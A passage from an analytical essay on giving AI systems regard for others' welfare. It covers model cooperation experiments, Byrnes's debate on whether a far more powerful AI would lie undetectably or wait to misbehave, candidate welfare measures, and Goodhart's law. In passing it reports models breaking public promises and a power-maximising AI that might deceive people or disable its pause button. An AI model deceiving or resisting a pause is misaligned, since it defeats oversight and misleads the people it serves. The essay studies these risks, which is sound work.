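The same researchers also selected samples of reasoning about long-run consequences from a public goods game and trained one of the models, Mistral-7B, on them. With eighty visible rounds, its cooperation rose by between 14.7 and 79.3 percentage points in that game and three others. The cooperation therefore carried over to new games, but not necessarily because of altruism. The agents had instructions to aim for long-term reward, and the training made them better at thinking about it. An agent can cooperate in a new game simply because it understands that cooperation brings more reward over time.

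In *COOPSHIFT*, several of the same researchers (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) looked for the stage of training at which the problem arises. They compared three versions of each of seven models: the raw text predictor, the model after training to imitate good answers, and the model after further training on preferences or rewards. Extending the visible record from two rounds to forty lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the raw models, 8 after imitation training and 11 after the final stage.

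The raw models are a doubtful benchmark for judging whether training for helpfulness makes models less cooperative. In a three-player prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated about 54 percent of the time whether helping did a lot of good or very little relative to what the helper gave up, which looks much like guessing. The fully trained models cooperated 9 to 12 percent of the time in a game whose instructions told them to maximise their long-run points. Some of the decline may be because the models started to understand the game.

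*COOPSHIFT* found that fully trained models contributed 8.6 percentage points more often than versions trained only by imitation in a one-off public goods game, but that this advantage disappeared in repeated play. Testing models with single questions may therefore give a misleading picture of how they behave over repeated interactions.

Cooperation shows no consistent trend as models become more capable. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained to reason at length become free-riders in public goods games. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested nine models in dilemmas framed in moral terms, such as whether to train a product on data that violates users' privacy. The moral framing raised cooperation in all nine, but none was consistently moral, and the share of moral choices ranged from 76.3 percent for the small GPT-4o-mini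 down to 7.9 percent for Qwen-3-235B, a much larger reasoning model.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the largest comparison, with 25 models and 38 games. The models were about equally good at coordinating and competing, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 percent. Which company trained a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size or reasoning ability. Anthropic's cheaper models cooperated about 40 percent of the time and its strongest around 70 percent. Among OpenAI's smaller models, cooperation fell from 50.3 to 1.5 percent over successive generations, while Google's rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent. A developer therefore can't assume that the next round of training will preserve a model's level of cooperation.

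### The last round and the partner who never pays back

Selfish and altruistic players behave alike while their partner can still retaliate, so the last round is one of the few points in these games where behaviour is some evidence of motives.

Affonso found a sharp difference between models in ten-round games. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 almost always cooperated in round one and still cooperated 56 to 57 percent of the time in round ten. People in comparable experiments usually cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time by the end. Gemini 3 Pro behaved as a selfish player concerned about its reputation would. It cooperated 86.9 percent of the time in round one, stayed above 54 percent through round nine, and never cooperated in round ten. Its written reasoning also changed in round ten, from words like "trust" and "reputation" to "strategic" and "defect".

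Affonso interprets the Claude pattern as cooperation valued for its own sake, but allows that these models may not be inclined to reason backwards from the last round. The 57 percent rate of final-round cooperation is another difficulty for this interpretation. The games included the prisoner's dilemma from the worked example, in which an agent with *w* above 2/3 would cooperate in every final round and an agent with no regard for its partner would never do so. The observed rate fits neither, so any fixed concern for the partner behind it is weak or works only some of the time.

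*COOPSHIFT* showed models the same past play and told them either that the round was the last or that another would almost certainly follow. In a game where players draw on a common resource, the prospect of another round raised restraint by about 6 percentage points in the raw models, 14 after imitation training and 25 after the final training stage. In the public goods game it made almost no difference on average, so models that appear strategic in one game may not in another.

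Pairing a model with a partner who doesn't reciprocate can also distinguish altruism from cooperation that depends on getting something back. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained some copies of Qwen3-32B on invented documents in which people who use AI mostly wanted to help others, and other copies on documents in which they mostly wanted to exploit others. Each model then had $10 and could send any whole-dollar amount to a person, who received three times that sum and could return some of it. The experimenters showed the models a record of ten exchanges in which the person had returned little to earlier partners. Models trained on the prosocial documents still sent $4.3 on average, while those trained on the antisocial documents sent almost nothing.

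Under the basic formula, an agent with *w* above 1/3 does best to send all ten dollars, even to an exploiter who returns nothing, because each dollar costs the sender 1 and gives the other player 3. Backmann and colleagues note earlier findings that ethical training may also make language models easier to exploit. But the prosocial models sent nothing when the record showed only three bad exchanges.

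The prosocial models also weren't rewarded for benefiting other people. They had been given text that described users as well-meaning, so they may have given more because they expected better of the person, which is trust rather than altruism. However, they still gave more to a user of AI than the antisocial models did when the rules prevented any return. This suggests altruism, although the antisocial models varied a lot between training runs.

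Malenfant reports the most suggestive evidence of regard for another agent. In a simplified version of the warning game, scripted partners always behaved the same way, while the tested model's share of the joint reward varied. When that share was low, looking up the partner's danger helped the pair but left the model worse off. GPT-5.6 Sol never looked it up when its share was just below the break-even point and always did when its share was just above. Claude Opus 4.8 looked it up in 46.3 percent of the cases where doing so left it worse off, and Claude Fable 5 in 97.9 percent, although both had answered every question about the payoffs correctly. Their written reasons sometimes mentioned the loss and gave priority to sparing the other agent an unsafe choice.

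In the full game, however, Fable 5 looked up the partner's danger about half the time when doing so was free and never when it cost 0.40. If Fable had learned to care about its partner, that care did not carry over to the new format.

### Does decency need an equal?

The agents in Cleanup and Harvest had equal power, and how much this mattered depends on why they cooperated. In Harvest groups that an envious agent kept in check with fines, an agent immune to fines would not have had that reason to learn restraint. The guilt penalty in Cleanup did not depend on any agent's power to punish others.

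In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose a selfish agent is so much stronger than its tit-for-tat partner that retaliation reduces its reward by only 1 instead of 3. Defecting once gains it 2, so it benefits from defecting however likely another round is. An agent with *w* of at least 2/3 still has nothing to gain by defecting, because its reward also counts the harm to the partner, which is still 3. In theory, then, an other-regarding reward can prevent defection however large the imbalance of power. But the motive an agent learns may differ from its reward. An agent trained among equals may have learned to treat others well only when they can punish it for treating them badly.

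Byrnes argues both sides of this question in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist says that when Byrnes is tempted to be dishonest, he imagines someone catching him and feels ashamed, but he imagines this only because it is at least faintly plausible. An AI far more capable than people could think of lies that nobody would ever uncover, and then nothing would hold it back. On this view, wanting approval keeps people cooperative while they have comparable power and can shame each other, but it would not protect them from a much more powerful AI.

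The optimist replies that fear of getting caught was never the main motive. Byrnes dreads being caught in a lie even by someone who wouldn't much mind, yet is hardly bothered if he annoys someone by disagreeing openly, as long as he is confident that he's right. He takes pride in being honest and correct, and can't stand failing to be. People can also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character. Nobody can brainwash a cartoon character into admiring them, so this kind of motive gives an agent no reason to seize control of its judges. The optimist answers the worry that power corrupts with the example of Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power for thirty years and, in Byrnes's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble.

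*Reward Function Design* makes the same case with a thought experiment. An all-powerful being offers Byrnes a bubble tea for his spouse if he presses a button that destroys a planet of peaceful aliens, and nobody will ever know he did it. He refuses. By contrast, an AI in training that keeps getting away with small violations is rewarded for each one and learns to try bigger ones. Byrnes argues that the cases differ because his own choice had personal consequences even with no one watching.

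The pessimist can reasonably reply that pride may wear off. People who lack social contact, or who have unchecked power over others, sometimes start to behave erratically or badly, so imagined approval may need to be supplemented with real approval. Byrnes leaves that question open. He thinks some virtuous motives can withstand an extreme imbalance of power, but only with the right set-up. He is more confident that fear of getting caught would not be enough, because an AI with only that motive would wait to misbehave until it had a really good plan.

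The optimist may well be right about people, but the reply does little to support an other-regarding term by itself, because the term doesn't include pride. It rewards an agent for how others fare, whereas Byrnes traces pride to a separate reward for being well thought of, which people can also give themselves by imagining an onlooker. This difference matters for honesty. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) measured how often language models broke public promises. When breaking a promise would benefit the model without harming the group, the models broke it 72.9 percent of the time on average. Most were less willing to break one at the others' expense. An agent with a positive *w* can behave the same way, since a lie that leaves everyone better off raises its total reward.

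Byrnes would try to instill pride in honesty by starting from something the AI already dislikes for its own sake, such as being confused. He thinks a dislike of confusion can grow into pride in being clear and truthful with others, as he believes it did in him. He is still unsure of the mechanism and admits that the plan looks convoluted.

The game experiments don't settle the dispute between the optimist and the pessimist. A last round or a scripted partner takes away the partner's power to punish, but the developers can still read the transcript and retrain the model. A model that had learned to please its developers would therefore have as much reason to behave well in the last round as in the first. To test premise 6 properly, researchers would have to train agents among equals and then make one far stronger than the rest, in a setting where it had good reason to believe nobody could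 see what it did.

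## What should stand for another person's good?

Premise 1 is that something measurable can stand for how well a person's life goes, as the other agent's reward does in the orchard games. Researchers have suggested at least five candidates: the reward signals in a person's brain, and the person's pleasure, approval, preferences, and power to reach whatever goals they have.

In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin proposes testing a candidate by asking whether a life that scores very highly on it would be good for the person living it. Philosophers disagree about what makes a life good. Hedonists say pleasure, desire theorists say getting what one wants, and objective-list theorists name several goods that count whether or not anyone wants them. Butlin uses an objective list as a checklist, which includes pleasure, happiness, friendship, virtue, knowledge, achievement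 and the development of one's abilities.

Butlin also uses Robert Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment from 1974 about a machine that gives you any experiences you like. You could believe you were writing a great novel or making a friend while floating in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Many philosophers judge that such a life would not be good, however it felt, so Butlin is wary of any measure that would give it a high score. A committed hedonist would accept the machine, but most people presumably don't want an AI to put them in one.

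### The reward in a person's brain

The nearest human equivalent of an orchard agent's reward is whatever trains the brain. Butlin describes a person's reward function as an innate disposition to treat certain stimuli as good or bad when learning what to value. Food, sex and some social contact count as good, and injury and illness as bad. People have to learn to value ice cream, books and particular friendships, so these are not rewards in this sense.

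A person's reward function is a good candidate because it describes what they value most fundamentally, since their other values grow out of it and depend on circumstances. If social rewards require real friends and family, a high-reward life contains plenty of food, good relationships and little physical suffering. It would also include knowledge and growing abilities if progress in learning is itself rewarding, as some theorists propose to explain why people explore, play and learn without being paid to. Hewson adds that people's reward functions include motives for autonomy and freedom, which is one reason he wants AI to maximise people's reward.

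Butlin's doubts start with the boundary between the agent and its environment. In textbook reinforcement learning, the reward reaches the agent from outside. Animals receive no such signal from the outside world, so an animal's brain must judge from sights and tastes how good the situation is, and then generate the reward signal itself. Andrew Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, concluded that the agent in the theory corresponds to something inside the mind, and that the rest of the brain is part of the agent's environment. On that view, electrodes that triggered the signal would give the animal a high-reward life.

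It is also unclear how reward relates to pleasure. If they are the same, any very pleasant life is highly rewarding, including life in the experience machine. This doesn't follow if pleasure is only a signal of reward, or one kind of reward among several.

Butlin still questions whether people have a reward function at all. Researchers widely accept that the human brain learns values through several systems. If those systems use different rewards, there is no single function for an AI to maximise. Reinforcement learning may also be a poor model of how people choose.

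Whether the candidate passes therefore depends on what "reward" means. It does well if reward requires real food and real friends, but badly if reward is a signal in the brain, which is unfortunately the version an instrument could most easily read.

### Reading the reward off behaviour

Developers can't record everyone's brain activity, so many have hoped to infer people's rewards from their behaviour, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone is not enough to determine those rewards.

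We can model a person as a reward function and a planner. The planner is everything that turns the reward function into actions, including the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions, and for any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

Suppose Ana buys a lottery ticket every Friday. Here are four explanations:

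- She wants to be richer, and she overestimates her chances of winning.
- She wants to be poorer, and her planning reliably picks whatever serves her wishes worst.
- She wants nothing, and a fixed rule in her head produces all her actions.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, as an end in itself.

Watching Ana for longer doesn't help. If she wins and collects the money, the second explanation still fits, since collecting it is the worst thing that someone who wants to be poor could do. An altruistic AI that believed the second explanation would empty her bank account.

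Armstrong and Mindermann show that, surprisingly, the first and most sensible explanation is not the simplest. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Every explanation that fits has to reproduce Ana's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The third and fourth explanations add almost nothing to that description, so they are among the simplest possible. The first is longer because it has to separate what Ana wants from how she goes wrong. The second is about as long as the first, because reversing both the reward and the planner takes only a few extra symbols.

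The length of a program depends on the programming language, so somebody could design a language in which the sensible explanation is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that no reasonable language would make it that short, but they don't claim to have fully proved that part.

People's wishes may be knowable even though no amount of observation is enough to reveal them. People often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, so they must share some assumptions about what others want and how others fail to get it. The developer has to build such assumptions into the AI.

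### The kindness formula

Hewson's two papers on kindness make an assumption of this sort. In the second paper, Hewson defines kindness as maximising

> the sum, over every individual the AI knows of, of (reward now + *γ* × reward one step later + *γ*² × reward two steps later + …)

where *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. To fill in the rewards, the AI assumes that other people's reward functions resemble its own.

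The first paper shows how this might work in a chatbot. The model writes a reply, then writes the message it expects the person to send back. It swaps the names on the messages, so that the person's message appears to be its own, and works out the reward it would have received for that message, which stands for the person's reward.

Part of a chatbot's own reward comes from a system trained on human ratings of its answers. The procedure would therefore judge a person's good partly by how well their next message would score as a chatbot's answer. Someone who answered a kind reply with an angry, confused message about a death in the family would seem to be doing badly because the message was badly written. In the orchard, agents that judged others by their own rewards could not tell when apples were worth more to another agent, and a chatbot differs from a person far more than those agents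 differed from each other. Hewson concedes that people's wants will differ greatly from the model's and says a solution will need a better theory of other minds.

People make the same mistake on a smaller scale. *Social drives 1* describes how sympathy can lead one person to want another to be in situations that the first would like but the second wouldn't.

### Pleasure

Pleasure is easier to observe than brain reward because people express it outwardly, and even babies and people who can't speak can do so. It also appears on every common list of what makes a life good. Hibbard proposed in 2001 that simple machines first learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build that recogniser into more intelligent machines as their source of reward.

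Hibbard anticipated some problems in his slide *What is This Thing Called Love?*, where he has the machines predict people's quality of life so that they would consider more than whether people are smiling now. He also rejects using a single average for everyone's happiness. If three people have happiness levels of 8, 6 and 1, the average rises from 5 to 7 if the unhappiest person dies. Hibbard wanted machines to value every person and to leave alone anyone who wished to be left alone.

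In *Magical Categories* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the dangers of advanced AI, objected that a machine rewarded for human smiles might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Even if the machine had learned from examples of real people smiling, a tiny pattern of molecules might satisfy its recogniser just as well and take far fewer resources to make.

Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would recognise human expressions better than people do and would not be fooled. But the machine does not have to be fooled. It could know perfectly well that a pattern of molecules isn't a person and still make more of them, as long as the built-in recogniser rewarded it for doing so. Hibbard's reply works only if the recogniser improves along with the rest of the machine and treats as happiness only what people would. (How such errors grow as an AI pushes harder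 on its measure is a subject of its own.)

If engineers solved that problem and built a perfect pleasure meter, the experience machine would still score extremely well, and so would a drug that kept people blissful in bed for the rest of their lives. Most people would refuse either life, even though the meter would be measuring pleasure correctly. Yudkowsky's smiley faces are a different problem, a failure to measure pleasure.

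### Byrnes on sympathy and approval

Byrnes accepts this problem and looks to human nature for a solution. People take pleasure in each other's pleasure, yet they rarely drug their friends into permanent bliss. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* attributes this to two conflicting rewards.

Byrnes argues that Sympathy Reward, which makes a friend's pleasure pleasant and a friend's suffering unpleasant, produces, roughly, a desire for more pleasure and less displeasure by whatever means. A powerful AI with only this desire would ruthlessly maximise bliss. It might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, or kill everyone and fill the universe with hedonium, an imagined material arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. Byrnes says worse futures are possible, but he wants people to be free to live ordinary or adventurous lives, and thinks nearly everyone would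 agree.

*Social drives 1* finds the same tendency in people. It says sympathy gives them some motivation to put unhappy people into experience machines against their wishes, slip antidepressants into their drinks, and interrupt struggles they find meaningful. It mentions lobotomies as a historical case.

Approval Reward works the same way as Sympathy Reward, but in the special case where the other person is thinking about you. It makes people want their friends to like and admire them, and to give them credit for helping. Over time it also leads to pride, respect for other people's preferences and a habit of following social norms. Byrnes thinks that it usually outweighs Sympathy Reward when the two conflict, and that this is why most people don't want to drug their friends.

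One advantage of using approval as a stand-in for a person's good is that people can give or withhold it in words. Someone who hears about the heroin drip beforehand will disapprove. But an AI that pursues only approval can also go wrong. An AI that wanted only admiration could brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could adore it more. An AI with the more modest aim of pleasing people with its answers in the short term would try to convince them whether or not it was right. Byrnes points out that experts on AI alignment constantly disagree, so at least some of them must already find mistaken plans convincing.

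Byrnes doesn't know how to skip both rewards and directly give a brain-like AI a goal as complicated as doing whatever people would want if they knew more. He thinks developers could install goals that are simple, concrete, easy to check immediately, or tied to people's feelings, but none of the ones he can think of would be safe for a ruthless AI to pursue. He therefore wants honesty and helpfulness to be among the things the AI values for their own sake. As far as he can tell, these values have to come from pride, and so from Approval Reward.

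No one knows whether mixing Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward would work. Byrnes finds the effects of Approval Reward harder to predict than those of Sympathy Reward, and the two together harder still. He worries that the desire for outcomes will eventually override the desire to be honest and helpful. Human experience offers some guidance, but a world with very powerful AI would differ from any that people have lived in.

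Lobotomy shows a weakness in the argument. The neurologist who introduced the operation won a Nobel Prize in 1949, so the desire for approval can hardly have restrained the doctors who performed it. Approval Reward discourages only what admired people disapprove of, and many of them approved of lobotomy. Approval Reward would therefore protect people from an overzealous AI only as far as the AI admired people with good judgement.

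### Preferences

Many AI researchers would say that the person's own preferences should stand for their good. If most people would refuse the experience machine, a measure based on their preferences gives it a low score, while measures based on pleasure or the brain's signal do not. A preference-based measure can also count unpleasant but worthwhile things, such as training for a marathon, as good for the person.

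In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that this approach relies too heavily on preferences. They cover many topics briefly and say that they aren't offering a decisive argument for any single claim.

They start with how AI systems infer preferences. The usual model allows for mistakes but treats them as random:

> the probability of a choice is proportional to *e*^(*β* × its expected utility)

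At *β* = 0 the person chooses at random, and the larger *β* is, the more reliably they choose the best option. If one option is worth 1 and the other 0, the person picks the better one 73 percent of the time at *β* = 1 and 95 percent of the time at *β* = 3.

In this model, people choose the better option more often than the worse one. Suppose a smoker who wants to quit smokes on nine occasions out of ten. Under the model, this is evidence that the smoker prefers smoking, and a longer record strengthens that evidence. But people make systematic mistakes, as the smoker does, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to a developer who tries to learn those mistakes along with the preferences.

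The smoker also shows that "preference" can mean more than one thing. Butlin distinguishes a disposition to choose something from a judgement that it is better. The smoker is disposed to choose the cigarette but judges it better to abstain.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also question whether people already have a full set of preferences that could be discovered. Someone choosing between a career in music and staying near an ailing parent may not value the two on a single numerical scale. People often construct a preference when they have to decide, using reasons and values they already hold. Their preferences also depend on context and company, and change over time.

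Changes in what a person wants are the hardest problem for a measure based on preferences. Suppose a woman at twenty wants above all to be a concert pianist, and at forty she is glad she became a nurse. An AI that helps her at twenty has to decide which of these preferences count, and adding them up requires a way to weigh them against each other, which she may not have. The problem is worse if the AI's help influences which preferences she ends up with, since the AI could then choose the ones that are easiest to satisfy.

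Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would keep learned rewards for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. Elsewhere, they want AI systems to follow norms that suit their roles and that all stakeholders have agreed on, such as the ideal of a good assistant. This is a serious alternative, but it doesn't supply the number that premise 1 needs for an other-regarding term. The developer would have to turn the ideal into a score, which would raise the same questions again.

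### The power to reach one's own goals

If an AI can't find out what people want, it might still help them by keeping their options open. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, used this idea to train helper agents. Their simplest measure of another agent's choice is the number of states that agent can reach within a fixed number of steps. A second measure also accounts for how likely each state is. By this measure, an agent equally likely to end up in any of four places has 2 bits of choice, and an agent that can end up in only one place has none.

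The case for using choice as the measure is that money, health and freedom of movement are useful for almost any goal. Earlier mathematical work showed that, under certain conditions, the best course of action for most goals leads towards more options. This makes choice a reasonable stand-in for a person's good when their goal is unknown, but it doesn't guarantee that more options will help a particular person.

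The helpers did well in small games. In one, the helper learned to stand on a switch that held a door open so the other agent could reach an apple. In another, the two agents could collect apples only together, and the helper did almost as well as one that received the other agent's true reward. When adversaries chased an agent, helpers trained to preserve that agent's choice protected it better than helpers trained on its true reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that the choice measure worked better because it gave the helpers feedback at every step, while the true reward changed only when the adversaries caught the agent.

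For the two harder games, they used a shortcut that measures how much choice the other agent has by how undecided it is about its next move. This worked in those games, but taken literally it implies that someone who knows exactly what to do next has hardly any choice.

The helper failed in a version of the door game where the apple lay at the end of a narrow passage and the other agent needed no help. With a short planning horizon, the helper blocked the entrance, because an agent in a dead end has few options. A longer horizon fixed this. But people often choose to limit their options, for example by having children or taking monastic vows. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) consider perhaps the main risk of their own, related method to be that a helper that maximises someone's power may work against a goal that requires giving up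 other goals.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count goals instead of states and extend the idea to many people. For each goal that a person might have, the AI estimates how likely the person would be to achieve it by trying, given their knowledge and mistakes. It then calculates

> power in bits = log₂ *X*, where *X* is the sum over all goals of (chance of success)^*ζ*

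With *ζ* = 2, the value used in the test, unreliable options count for less. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has *X* = 2, or 1 bit of power. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, each with two different possible outcomes, can reach any one of four goals with probability 1/2. That gives *X* = 4 × 1/4 = 1, or 0 bits of power.

Each person contributes −1/*X* to the total that combines people's power. Taking away someone's last choice between two certain outcomes lowers their *X* from 2 to 1 and their contribution from −1/2 to −1, a loss of 1/2. Another person who starts with *X* = 2 can never gain a full 1/2, even with millions of new options, because −1/*X* never reaches zero. The formula therefore prevents anyone's last choice from being traded for somebody else's luxury, which a plain sum would not do.

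Heitzig and Potham tested the method in a small grid with one robot and one simulated person behind a locked door. The robot did not know where the person wanted to go, but in all five training runs it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. They also derived from the equations that, in other situations, such an AI would avoid giving people more options than they can handle and would ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible.

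Some of the other predictions are less welcome. The AI might give people false beliefs about one another if that made them better at reaching their goals. If it considered itself very helpful, it might disable its pause button. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure whether to call these effects undesirable, because the AI would cause them only when they increase total human power. But that reasoning judges the power measure by its own standard. Most people would object to an AI that deceived them and couldn't be paused, and that is a reason to doubt that power is all that matters.

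### When one person's power costs another theirs

Many AI assistants will work for one person while other people are around. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects a bystander. In a small grid with walls and boxes, an assistant moved boxes for a user while a bystander pursued their own goals. An agent's empowerment was, roughly, how much its actions over three steps determined the resulting state. The assistant counted as disempowering the bystander if the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

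One type of assistant maximised the user's empowerment, and the other inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it. The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant could do | Maximised the user's empowerment | Inferred the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
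| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Neither assistant had any reason to harm the bystander. In some layouts, an assistant that could only push boxes stayed on the bystander's goal. An assistant that inferred the user's goal, when able to freeze the bystander, did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The other assistant already expected random movements when it calculated the user's empowerment, so it had less to gain from stopping them.

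The percentages depend on using a random assistant as the baseline. In one layout, the bystander began trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because freeing the bystander did nothing for the user. This counts as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box by accident. It would not count if the baseline were an assistant that did nothing, since the bystander would have been just as trapped.

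Yang and colleagues also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's with equal weight. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of cases and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly. A measure of one person's good can be right for that person and still lead an AI to harm others, so it matters whose good the objective includes.

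### Four acts compared

The table below is an illustration based on judgement, and nobody has measured these effects. It assumes a person who hasn't asked for brain stimulation, has refused a medical treatment that would work, wants to learn a difficult skill, and can turn the entertainment off at any time. "Brain reward" means the reward signal in the brain.

Teaching the skill is the only one of the four acts that is eventually good by every stand-in. A developer who tested an altruistic AI only on acts like teaching couldn't notice that the stand-ins differ on the other three. Preferences come closest to what most people would say about all four acts, but only if the AI goes by the person's considered judgement, which is harder to observe than their clicks.

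| Act | Brain reward | Pleasure | Approval | Preferences | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant brain stimulation | Rises sharply | Rises sharply, if it feels good | Low beforehand, perhaps high once it starts | Against | Falls sharply, since the person no longer does anything |
| Secret medical treatment | Rises | Rises | Unchanged while secret, falls if discovered | Against | Rises with better health, despite the overruled choice |
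| Teaching a skill | Rises, if learning is rewarding | May fall at first, then rises | May dip during practice, then rises | In favour | Rises |
| Endless easy entertainment | Rises | Rises | Rises | In favour by clicks, perhaps against on reflection | Little change, since the person can stop |

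## When the measure of someone's good is pushed too hard

In the orchard games, the other-regarding term contained the other agent's exact reward. An AI that serves a person has only a measured reward, which can differ from the person's welfare. A fitness tracker, for example, still counts steps taken on a sprained ankle. The AI can also misestimate the measured reward, because it learned from limited data. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that neither source of error can be eliminated, because nobody can write a formula for everything people want and training data are always finite.

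Both gaps matter more as the AI gets better at finding actions that score highly. This is Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The amount of harm depends on the kind of error in the measure. The examples below assume that the person stays the same, because an AI that raises its score by changing the person creates the further problem of manipulation.

### Choosing the best of a thousand actions

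Suppose an AI can choose among 1,000 actions. Each action's effect on the person's welfare is drawn at random from a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The measured reward is this effect plus an error, drawn independently from the same distribution. The AI takes the action with the highest measured reward.

The highest of 1,000 standard normal draws is about 3.24 on average. The measured reward is the sum of two draws, so its standard deviation is √2, and the winning action measures about

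> 3.24 × √2 ≈ 4.6

An action can score that high because it is good for the person or because measurement error raised its score. Welfare and error vary equally here, so each accounts for half of the top action's score on average, and the person's welfare is about 2.3. An AI that could measure welfare without error would have delivered 3.24.

The second gap makes things worse. If the AI sees only an estimate of the measured reward, with another independent error of the same size, it will expect about 5.6 from its choice, but the measured reward will be about 3.7 and the person will get about 1.9.

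Searching harder still helps in this example. With a million actions and only the first gap, the highest-scoring action has a measured score of 6.9 and delivers 3.4 in welfare. But the measure is much less reliable for ranking the top candidates, since its correlation with welfare is 0.71 across all actions and only about 0.24 among those that score above 4.6.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this the benign case. They prove that when the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, the correlation goes to zero while the goal keeps rising without limit. The example, where both vary equally, behaves the same way. As the measure rises, the goal stays below some level short of its maximum in their weak case and falls to its minimum in their strong case.

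### A few enormous errors

Extreme values are very rare in a normal distribution and much more common in a heavy-tailed one. Suppose welfare is still standard normal, but the size of the error exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*² for any *x* above 1, and the error is equally likely to be positive or negative. More than half of the errors are smaller than 1.5 in size, but the largest positive error among 1,000 actions is typically about 27.

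Differences of 2 or 3 in welfare hardly matter next to an error of 27. The AI nearly always picks the action with the largest error, and since the error is unrelated to welfare, the person's welfare averages only about 0.1. With a million actions, the average falls to about 0.004. The more powerful search has made the AI less useful, and the person now does hardly better than if it chose at random.

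In this example, welfare only returns to its average, but Majka and El-Mhamdi show that it can fall to its minimum if the error depends on the goal. In their example, the goal has a minimum of 0 and an average of 1, and errors tend to be larger when it is low. As the measure rises, the expected goal falls towards 0. In one version, the expected goal is roughly 1/*m*² among actions that measure above *m*, or about a hundredth when *m* is 10. Surprisingly, the goal falls faster when the error has a thinner tail, so the way the error depends on the goal can matter as much as the tail. A welfare survey would have a similar pattern if the people doing worst were the most likely to stop answering.

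Maier and colleagues argue convincingly that a developer can't tell in advance which case applies, because working out the distribution of the errors would require knowing the true goal. Their further claim that the strong case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI is harder to establish. The theorems cover particular distributions, and not knowing how heavy a tail is isn't evidence that it is heavy. However, there is presumably a limit to how much better a person's day can get, and many instruments have no limit on their readings, which makes heavy-tailed errors more likely.

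### Errors that aren't random

A measure can also go wrong without any randomness, by leaving something out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied an AI with limited resources and an objective that covers only part of what a person values. As Maier and colleagues summarise it, optimisation gives up arbitrarily large amounts of what the objective omits for arbitrarily small gains in what it includes.

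Suppose an AI splits 16 hours of someone's week between exercise and time with friends. The person's welfare is the natural logarithm of the exercise hours plus the natural logarithm of the hours with friends, so each extra hour of either adds less than the one before. The measured reward counts only the exercise.

| Exercise | Friends | Measured reward | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 12 hours | 1.39 | 3.87 |
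| 8 hours | 8 hours | 2.08 | 4.16 |
| 12 hours | 4 hours | 2.48 | 3.87 |
| 15 hours | 1 hour | 2.71 | 2.71 |
| 15.9 hours | 0.1 hours | 2.77 | 0.46 |

At first, the AI helps, because the person was exercising too little. Past the halfway point, every further gain in the measure lowers welfare overall. The last step raises the measured reward by 0.06 and lowers welfare by 2.25. Welfare has no lower limit in this formula, so an AI that kept going would take away the person's last minutes with friends for a tiny gain in measured reward.

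Measures learned from people's choices have another systematic error, because people often choose things they don't enjoy in order to get something else. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that standard methods of learning rewards from choices can assign reward to these things as if people valued them for their own sake.

Their example has three states, which could stand for ordinary life, packing a suitcase and going on holiday. Suppose an ordinary day is worth 0, a day of packing −1 and a day of holiday 20, and the next chance to pack comes about 100 days after each holiday. The best policy is to pack and go whenever possible, which averages about 0.19 a day. Suppose also that the AI has noticed that people choose to pack and has learned to value packing at +1. By its measure, keeping the person packing forever yields 1 a day, while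 letting them leave yields 0.21. It therefore chooses endless packing, which is really worth −1 a day and is the worst possible policy.

Marklund and colleagues prove that, in their example, even slight confusion of this kind leads to the worst outcome if the end is valuable and rare enough. They leave it to future work to determine how often real environments are like this. The example depends on people being able to enjoy the end only rarely but repeat the means at will, which is true of many things people look forward to.

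### Reward models past their peak

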